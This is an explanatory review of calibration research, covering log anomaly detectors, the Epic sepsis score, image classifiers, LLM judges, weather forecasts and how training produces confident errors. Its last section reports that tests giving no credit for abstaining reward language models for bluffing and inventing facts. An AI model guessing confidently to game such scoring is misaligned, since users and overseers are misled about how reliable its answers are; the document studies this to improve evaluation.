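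In the model-size experiment, accuracy was above 0.999 and CoE below 0.99 at every size. Those figures are compatible with perfect calibration. CoE may have risen only because the larger networks gave more of their predictions a confidence close to 1.

The comparison between normal and anomalous logs has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that for three of the five detectors, calibration error was more than ten times as high on anomalous logs as on normal ones, but a calibrated detector can show the same gap. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 logs are anomalous, and that a detector can't tell them apart from the rest and calls all 1,000 normal with confidence 0.99. The detector is calibrated because 99% of its predictions are correct, yet its ECE is 0.01 on the normal logs and 0.99 on the anomalous ones. Nobody knows the true label at the time of the prediction, so a model can't be expected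 to be calibrated for each true label, as it can for each invoice layout.

The detectors are still at fault if they had information that could have separated the missed anomalies from normal logs. The best evidence that they did comes from LoRD (Log Reconstruction and Distance), a correction Li and colleagues propose. It works on a trained detector and changes its confidence but not its labels.

LoRD uses the detector's hidden representation of a log, which is the list of numbers the network computes before it chooses a label. It trains two small networks, called autoencoders, to compress these representations and then rebuild them. One learns only from logs that the detector correctly labeled normal, and the other only from logs it correctly labeled anomalous. For a new log, LoRD passes the representation through the autoencoder for the predicted label and measures how far the rebuilt version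 is from the original. A large distance means that the log doesn't resemble those the detector has correctly given that label.

Two thresholds then divide the distances into three ranges. For a log labelled normal, LoRD sets the confidence to 1 if the distance is small, leaves it unchanged in the middle range, and moves it towards 0.5 if the distance is large. For a log labelled anomalous, LoRD moves the confidence towards 1 if the distance is small and sets it just above 0.5 if the distance is large.

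LoRD produced the lowest CoE in all 20 combinations of detector and log, with values between 0.50 and 0.70. Without LoRD, CoE ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, had little effect on CoE and sometimes raised it. For the detector LightLog on the Thunderbird log, CoE rose from 0.656 to 0.973.

A CoE near 0.5 is partly a result of LoRD's design, which moves suspicious cases to 0.5. A model that always output 0.5 would get a perfect score. It is more informative that confidence stayed high on anomalies the detectors caught. For the detector LogRobust on the Spirit log, LoRD gave an average confidence of 0.999 to caught anomalies and 0.51 to missed ones. The hidden representation therefore contained information about which predictions were wrong that the detector's own confidence did not reflect.

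The drawback is that LoRD can give low confidence to correctly labelled normal logs. Their average confidence in the same combination was 0.94, which is what LoRD would produce if it gave 0.5 to about 12% of them and 1 to the rest. An operator who inspected every low-confidence log could have a great many to check. Setting confidence to 1 is also risky because any missed anomaly that resembles a normal log gets the highest possible confidence. Li and colleagues add that the thresholds may be unstable if the validation data contain few errors, that ECE or the Brier score may get worse, and that the method needs access to the detector's internals, which rules out many commercial models.

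### A risk score in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found poor calibration and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures from three sites. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the score missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

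A low score on a patient who later develops sepsis is a confident error. When only 7% of patients have the condition, even a calibrated score can produce many such errors, for the same reason as the log detectors. The validation showed that this score was also poorly calibrated.

The move to a new hospital explains only part of the difference from Epic's results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and wasn't wrong. A model can look accurate or inaccurate on the same patients, depending on the definition used.

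The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Such a score can do well in a retrospective test and still give no useful warning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.62 when they included some predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded those predictions.

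Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning chance explains almost none of the variation between results. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

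Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients, and all four health systems in the main independent test did so. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in those systems and ran both versions on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, the researchers found the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

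| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Reading the scores as percentages is also risky. At MetroHealth, every flagged encounter scored at least 35, but only 20% involved sepsis, so a nurse who took 35 to mean a 35% chance would overestimate the risk. This doesn't prove the model is miscalibrated, because Epic's scores need not be probabilities.

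The second version is unreliable in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUROCs therefore describe only patients for whom the model could give a usable score in time. And because every site had adjusted the model, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

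### Images unlike the training data

With image classifiers, researchers can study changed conditions more systematically because they can alter the pictures by known amounts. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident even on ordinary photographs. Later studies found that calibration worsened when the pictures were blurred, noisy or otherwise different from the training data. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that newer designs were more accurate, better calibrated and less affected by such changes.

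In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found a more complicated pattern. They compared three older networks with three from the early 2020s on the ImageNet photograph collection and 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. Of these versions, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of damage, such as fog or motion blur, at five levels of severity.

On ordinary photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038. As the damage increased, the older networks became more overconfident, while the newer networks' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes.

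A network's ECE can fall on harder pictures even if the network doesn't adjust its confidence, so a falling ECE doesn't necessarily show robustness. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time and has an average confidence of 77%. If blur reduces its accuracy to 77% and its confidence doesn't change, its ECE can drop from 0.09 to zero. Hekler and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Damage to the pictures raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets some of the initial underconfidence.

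Their recalibration results are consistent with it. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary photographs, cut ConvNeXt's ECE on such photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. Correcting an underconfident network raises its confidence, which removes the safety margin that had protected it on damaged pictures. At the two highest levels of damage, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034. An operator who recalibrates on last year's data and finds an excellent ECE has learned little about how the model will behave on different data.

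Results on medical images differed from those on photographs. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on skin images and applied 15 kinds of artificial damage to the images. Calibration error rose with the error rate for every network, including the newer ones. They suggest that the robustness on photographs came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the networks' design. The study didn't separate those causes, which would have required training many networks from scratch, but it shows that good calibration on public photographs is weak evidence of good calibration on a clinic's scans.

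### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because having people read them all is too slow and expensive. A common task is to detect hallucinations, which are claims that the answering model made up or that contradict its sources. If the judge is confidently wrong, it can let through the errors it was meant to catch.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared six judges on 9,852 test items. Five were decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing an answer. The sixth was GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI that had to state its own probability. The items covered five kinds of error: false facts, invented facts, conflicts with a supplied source, self-contradictions and violated instructions.

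Four of the decision models were mildly overconfident, with ECEs from 0.083 to 0.136. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had an ECE of 0.187, and GPT-6 Sol had one of 0.157. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of each judge's errors that had a confidence of at least 0.9. It was 10% to 30% for the first four decision models, 47% for Luna and 69% for Sol.

This measure has the same weakness as confidence on error, because a judge that is nearly always very confident will make most of its errors at high confidence. Comparing the share of errors made at high confidence with the share of all decisions made at high confidence accounts for this.

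| Judge | Decisions at confidence 0.9 or more | Errors at confidence 0.9 or more | Error rate below 0.9 compared with above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 25% | 10% | about 3 times as high |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% | about 2 times as high |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 69% | about 3 times as high |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. By this measure, Sol's high confidence is about as informative as Clef's, although Sol's share of confident errors is almost seven times as large. That share still matters to an operator who accepts every verdict above 0.9, because only 12% of Sol's cases would get a second look, compared with 75% of Clef's.

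Luna's results are direct evidence of miscalibration at high confidence. Only 77% of its verdicts at 0.9 or more were right, but at least 90% would have been if it were calibrated. These confident errors made up about 15% of all its verdicts.

When Luna checked answers against a supplied source, it missed only 2% of the flawed answers but wrongly flagged 70% of the sound ones. Its verdicts on this task were right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, so reversing them in that range would have been more accurate. Across the decision models, differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and differences between models for only 15%, so a judge that is well calibrated on one kind of error may not be on another.

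Liu and colleagues then sent the best decision model's least confident verdicts to a second judge, and in some cases to a third. Accuracy, averaged over flawed and sound answers, rose by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on false facts, invented facts and source conflicts. No amount of referral helped on self-contradictions, and the 0.7-point gain on violated instructions could have been due to chance. Confidence separated right from wrong verdicts least well on violated instructions. On self-contradictions, the judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Of all the items that either Sol or Perplexity's decision model got wrong, half were missed by both.

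Sol's confidence was verbalised and the others' was computed, so their figures aren't fully comparable. Each task used a single prompt, and another wording might change the results. Two of the five kinds of error came from only one dataset each. The reference labels came from datasets with different definitions of error, so some apparent confident errors may be disagreements about the label.

### Why rain forecasts hold up

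Forecasters in the US National Weather Service have given the public percentage chances of rain since the 1960s. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published several years of these forecasts from Chicago. It rained about as often as the forecasters had said it would, over almost the whole range of probabilities. They were ordinary professionals making routine judgements, and they were neither consistently overconfident nor underconfident.

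Frequent feedback is the usual explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration. Suppose a forecaster issues two forecasts a day and gives an 80% chance of rain in one tenth of them. Rain should follow about 58 of those 73 forecasts each year. If it actually follows 70% of the time, the expected number is only 51. The shortfall of about 7 is roughly twice the standard deviation of 3.4, so an overconfidence of 10 percentage points is likely to become noticeable within a year or so. The forecaster can then say 70% on similar days and see whether the record improves.

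The quality of the feedback matters as much as its quantity. Forecasters can check a rain gauge within hours and get a clear result, whether they forecast a 10% or a 90% chance of rain. An operator who investigates every alarm from a log detector soon learns which were false, but may never discover the anomalies it missed. Operators would then regularly see evidence of the detector's less confident errors but very little of its most confident ones.

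Unlike a rain forecast, a sepsis alert may also change the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A doctor who sees an alert may be more likely to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But their definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so cases missed by both the model and the doctors don't count as errors.

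Feedback doesn't change a trained model's confidence until its operator uses it to recalibrate or retrain the model. Weather services do this routinely by fitting statistical corrections to the past errors of their computer models at each location. Local adjustment of the sepsis score follows the same principle, though with fewer cases and a less certain outcome.

Even in meteorology, the argument applies mainly to common events. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a tornado five times a year needs 20 years to collect 100 outcomes, and only about 10 of those would be tornadoes if the forecasts were calibrated. A good overall record on rain can also hide a recurring error on one kind of day, such as summer days when storms form over nearby hills, if opposite errors on other days offset it.

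## Why does a model repeat an error without doubting it?

A trained model applies the same computation whenever it gets the same kind of input, and that computation produces both the answer and the confidence. If an error recurs at high confidence, something in training must have made the answer wrong and the confidence high. Several causes can do this, alone or together.

### How training makes a wrong answer confident

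Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. Language models learn to predict the next token in the same way. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, and it never reaches zero. After a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making the scores larger.

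If there are only two classes and their scores differ by $z$, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor greater than 1 is temperature scaling in reverse, and it raises the confidence of every answer, including wrong answers on new data. Guo and colleagues offered this explanation for the overconfidence of their image networks in 2017.

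Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data stops falling, but that loss is an average. Suppose a model is always wrong on one pattern, which makes up 0.1% of the held-out cases, and right on all the others. If its confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999 on every case, the loss on the pattern rises from 4.6 to 6.9, which adds 0.002 to the average. The lower loss on the other cases reduces the average by 0.009. The average therefore falls overall, and training continues even though the model is becoming more confident in its errors.

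A wrong answer can come from a feature that predicted well in training. Suppose that the last amount on the page is the total in 9,990 of 10,000 training invoices. A system that learns to read the last amount is right on 99.9% of them, so a confidence of 0.999 is accurate. Learning other clues, such as the word "total", would barely reduce the loss, which is already close to zero. Then a new supplier sends invoices with the subtotal at the bottom and the total in a box at the top. The system reports the subtotal as the total on every one, with confidence 0.999, because its confidence reflects how well the feature worked in training, not whether the feature still applies.

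The first version of Epic's sepsis score may be a real example, since it used antibiotic orders as an input, and these are missing for patients in whom no doctor yet suspects an infection.

A model can become confident in an error that its training labels repeat. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training labels. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this property to explain why models that learn by imitating examples tend to be well calibrated. However, they are calibrated to the labels, which may be wrong. If clerks mistyped a random 20 of the 400 amounts on layout X, the best-fitting probability for the correct field is 0.95, but if they entered the subtotal all 400 times, the best-fitting probability for the subtotal is 1. The text that language models learn from can also repeat a misconception, and *LLMs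 Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) points out that a false claim can then produce the same internal signal as a true one.

### Reinforcement learning and instruction tuning

After learning from text, most language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs instead of supplying text to imitate. Rewards change which probabilities are best. Take a kind of question to which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and suppose that the model can't tell these cases apart. If the model answers A with probability $p$, cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is

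$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, so its output consistency is 1 on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time. Tests that give no credit for declining to answer encourage guessing for a similar reason, which the next section takes up.

Xie and colleagues argue that the usual algorithms behave much like this. These algorithms raise the probability of any output that earns more reward than expected, even if only slightly more, and repeated updates push that probability towards certainty. They tested this argument on Qwen3-4B, an open model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; and DPO, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer.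 They averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.88 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.79 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved calibration, at least on the tasks it covered. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell after GRPO and DPO, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning damages calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to higher accuracy, which brings it closer to an unchanged confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, DPO lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, yet ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172. A better test of whether reinforcement learning damages calibration would start from a model that had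 not yet been through it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, came closer to this. They compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On four-option exam questions, the average ECE was 0.06 before tuning, 0.19 after it, and 0.22 when the tuned models received the questions in chat format. ECE rose for all six models, although their accuracy improved. Instruction tuning usually combines imitation of examples with reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that the combination harms calibration. It is plausible that reinforcement learning causes most of the harm, but neither study isolates its effect.

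### Confidence in an answer already given

When an operator asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, that answer is already part of the text the model processes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's stated confidence depends on the answer being true. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. In cases where the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with another answer and left the rest of the conversation unchanged.

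Researchers measured the effect before the model stated a number, as the difference between its average raw score for high confidence figures (70 to 99) and for low ones (0 to 30). In one test, they tried four kinds of replacement with the Qwen model. For example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician.

| Replacement for the wrong answer | Example | Average change in the score difference |
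|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence dropped by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, plausible but false, or absurd. The model's high confidence was therefore tied to the answer it had given, whether or not that answer was true.

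Zhao and colleagues traced the effect to a small part of each network. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the score difference. Within each model, largely the same components were responsible on different sets of questions, which suggests that stated confidence reflects a general tendency to express high confidence more than an assessment of each fact. But the researchers looked for this mechanism only in cases where inserting the truth sharply reduced confidence. In other cases, inserting the truth raised confidence through different components, so stated confidence sometimes does respond to the truth.

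Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They presented each of the four options either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's own answers, depending on how they measured confidence, and 8 to 22 points higher with GPT-5.2, a commercial model. Only one option can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. It added up to between 135% and 243% for options from the user, and between 198% and 315% for options presented as the model's own. One pair of prompts also differed in asking about "your answer" or "the answer", so part of the difference may be due to wording.

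Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that this is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Their results are compatible with Zhao's. A model seems to be more confident in an answer when it appears in the model's own turn, and more confident still if the model would have produced that answer anyway. Both effects apply to an error that the model makes every time.

### Why reruns, small changes and ensembles miss these errors

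Many methods look for doubt by measuring how much a model's answers vary. Yax and colleagues define output consistency on a multiple-choice question as

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of options, $p_j$ is the probability that the model chooses option $j$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all options are equally likely. Suppose the model chooses one of four options with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The model is right 97% of the time if the favoured option is correct, but only 1% of the time if another option is correct. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct.

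Taking more samples from a model gives a better estimate of how likely it is to repeat an answer. If it gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, a standard calculation at the 95% level puts the chance of getting that answer again at 86% or more, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Another method is to make small changes to the input. Its users assume that confident errors are fragile, so that a slight disturbance will change the answer or at least unsettle the model. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, describes the alternative with a deliberately simple model of a system that updates its internal state $z$ step by step:

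$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + b + \eta_t$$

Suppose a model's state changes according to $x_{t+1} = A x_t + b + \eta_t$, where $A$ and $b$ are fixed and $\eta_t$ is random noise. If $A$ shrinks disturbances, the state settles around one point. For example, if the state is a single number, $A = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, that point is 2. If any state above 1.5 leads to the answer "yes" and the truth is "no", the system keeps returning to the wrong answer after small disturbances, because its stability doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

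Okutomi tested this possibility with 532 yes-or-no factual questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, got 36% of them wrong. It was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on 21% of all the questions, which is more than half of its errors. Okutomi then took 40 of the questions it had confidently got wrong and 40 it had answered correctly with the same high confidence, and ran their text through three open models. In each run, Okutomi added a little random noise to the numbers that represent the input and measured how far the model's final internal state moved in proportion to the noise.

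In Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement was 17.1 for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and 16.8 for those it answered confidently and correctly. The averages were 15.3 and 15.0 in a DeepSeek model, and 4.5 for both groups in Qwen2.5-7B. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance. Rewording 24 of the questions produced no clear difference in the two models tested. Prompting the models to look for missing evidence reduced the movement in all three, by 40% in Llama, but Okutomi points out that greater stability does not mean better calibration.

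This is weak evidence that confident errors are stable. Okutomi chose the questions, and no independent annotators checked them. A more serious problem is that GPT-4.1 mini made the errors, but the noise test used other models. Llama may have answered many of the "confidently wrong" questions correctly. The experiment suggests that these questions are not unusually sensitive to noise in general, but it didn't compare any model's own confident errors with its own confident successes.

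A third way to measure variation is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately, often on the same data with different random starting values. Disagreement between the models indicates doubt, and it can reveal errors that depend on chance in training. If some models happen to learn to read the last amount on an invoice while others learn to look for the word "total", they will disagree on layout X. But if all the training labels for layout X give the subtotal, every model learns to read the subtotal and they all agree.

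### Training a model to predict its own errors

A developer can also train a model to predict when it will be wrong. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to estimate its chance of being right before it answered, using the probability it then gave to the correct option as the target. They kept some topics out of the training data for testing.

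On those topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it. The models stated their confidence in words before training, but afterward an added layer estimated it from their internal states, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of training alone.

In arithmetic, where the test topic was similar to the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence estimates correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with the consistency of its outputs (0.84). In medicine, where the test topics were new, the correlation with consistency was stronger, at 0.94 compared with 0.81 for accuracy. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option on a medical question, its estimate was often high. No estimate fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

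When models trained on arithmetic moved on to science or medicine, their confidence estimates followed the consistency of their answers. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled the closest training questions, the more the estimate reflected consistency instead of accuracy. Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can detect how consistent its answers are on any question, but can learn how often it succeeds at a topic only from examples with known answers. They conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside".

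That conclusion is too broad if it covers all confident errors. LoRD, the correction for log detectors, identified confident errors from the detectors' internal representations, but it had labelled examples from the same logs. Its success therefore fits the finding that error prediction works close to the training data. An operator can probably train a model to recognise a recurring error, but only after noticing the pattern and verifying examples of it. The study also used fairly small models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

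### Confident errors on facts a model can answer

Models also make confident errors on questions that they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first selected trivia and search-engine questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked each question again after a different introduction. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob only needed to pass a difficult test, and the text contained spelling mistakes.

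Simhi and colleagues measured a model's certainty about its answer in three ways: by the probability of the first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely one, and by how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure, 10% to 40% of the errors were still above the certainty threshold. Instruction tuning made models more certain of their errors. About 20% of the errors of Mistral, an open model, had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. They also tested three filters that reject uncertain answers, and the one that relied on repeated sampling let through the most errors.

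*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by a similar group of researchers, extended this work with introductions that no user would consider misleading. Some simply told the model to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Three models wrongly answered 4% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times, and *HACK* classed 9% to 43% of these errors as high-certainty.

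For the introductions designed to resemble ordinary use, the error rate was between 4% and 11%. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that confident errors affect between 0.3% and 5% of the questions a model can answer. The change of introduction may not be the only cause of the errors, because the original prompts contained three worked examples and the later ones only one.

The researchers checked that the models retained the correct answers by adding a fixed adjustment to their internal states. Such an adjustment can't supply new facts. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. At least for the corrected errors in the first group, the network probably still contained the right answer when it gave the wrong one with high certainty.

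### Are confident errors stable or fragile?

The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence for the opposing view. Every error that Simhi and colleagues studied appeared only after they changed the introduction, so asking the question in its original form would have exposed it. Between 60% and 90% of the errors also fell below the certainty threshold, where a filter could catch them.

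Many errors come with low confidence. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks, using a single run per answer, and found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. They also let Qwen3-4B consult documents only when its confidence was below 0.1. It did so on 25% of the trivia questions and gained about half as much as it did from consulting documents every time. If errors had been unrelated to confidence, it should have gained about a quarter as much. Tan and colleagues found that repeated sampling can do at least as well for errors that the model didn't repeat every time.

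Reruns and thresholds are therefore a useful filter, even though they miss some errors. But these averages cover errors of all kinds, and the experiments on known facts deliberately excluded the questions most likely to produce stable errors. In *HACK*, the three models failed all six attempts on about 30% of the trivia questions and more than 60% of the search-engine questions. They got some attempts right and others wrong on only 3% to 5%. A model that fails six times may not give the same wrong answer each time, so sampling could still show doubt on many of these questions, but it would rarely produce a correct answer.

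How stable an error looks also depends on what the tester changes. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that appeared after the child's introduction with those that appeared after Bob's. When certainty was measured by token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions with a confident error in either version had one in both. Random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so the confident errors were not just noise. But if the two sets were of similar size, only about a third to a half of the confident errors in one version were also confident errors in the other. Many of them therefore depended on the wording, even though the model was highly certain within each version.

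In ordinary use, an error caused by the instructions can recur as reliably as one caused by wrong labels. A company usually sends the same instructions with every invoice and changes only the document. If those instructions cause the system to misread a particular layout, it will misread every invoice with that layout, and running the same prompt 20 times won't reveal the problem. Rewording the instructions might reveal it, but would do little against an error that comes from the training labels, because the system has learned the wrong answer.

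### Do different models share the same errors?

*HACK* compared errors between pairs of models on questions that both could answer. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong after the change of introduction, both got 9% to 16% wrong. If the two models made similar numbers of errors, each got wrong about 17% to 28% of the questions that the other did. That figure would have been 4% to 14% if the errors had been unrelated. A second model would therefore answer most of these questions correctly, but fewer than if the errors were independent.

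That result is close to the low overlap Tan and colleagues found, but far from the agreement on wrong answers in the test on Colombian law. The choice of questions explains some of the difference. *HACK* considered only facts that both models could answer, which excludes any misconception both learned from their training data.

Shared gaps in knowledge are much more common than shared lapses on known facts. The overlap between the questions that the *HACK* models could reliably answer was 0.82 for trivia questions and 0.64 for search-engine questions, where 1 would mean identical knowledge. Together with each model's own success rate, these figures imply that both models in a typical pair lacked a reliable answer to about 28% of the trivia questions and 60% of the search-engine questions. On such a question, the two models may well give different wrong answers, so the operator will see that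 something is wrong, unless the training text contains a common misconception about it. In that case, both models may give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

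## Do models that express doubt do better than overconfident ones?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can't lose points, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models still make up facts partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward bluffing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but under its rubric an "I don't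 know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

We can show by arithmetic that such tests reward guessing. How much this contributes to invented facts is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different grading rules.

Whether a cautious model is better than one that guesses depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose two models are given 100 four-option questions. Each can answer 60 correctly and can do no better than chance on the other 40. One model abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

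| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

The guessing model wins only if a wrong answer costs less than a third of a point.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

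$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. With a 0.8 chance the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but by its own formula that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

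An operator can work out $t$ from its costs. If a misread invoice costs 20 dollars to correct and a human check costs 2 dollars, accepting a reading unchecked is cheaper when its chance of being wrong is below 2/20, so $t$ is 0.9. If the check costs 10 dollars, $t$ is 0.5. Two companies with the same model and invoices can therefore be right to treat the same reading differently.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise no single model can be best. A model tuned for heavy penalties abstains too often when penalties are light. Some national exams, such as India's JEE, already announce a deduction for wrong answers. A tester who states the threshold can also vary it and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

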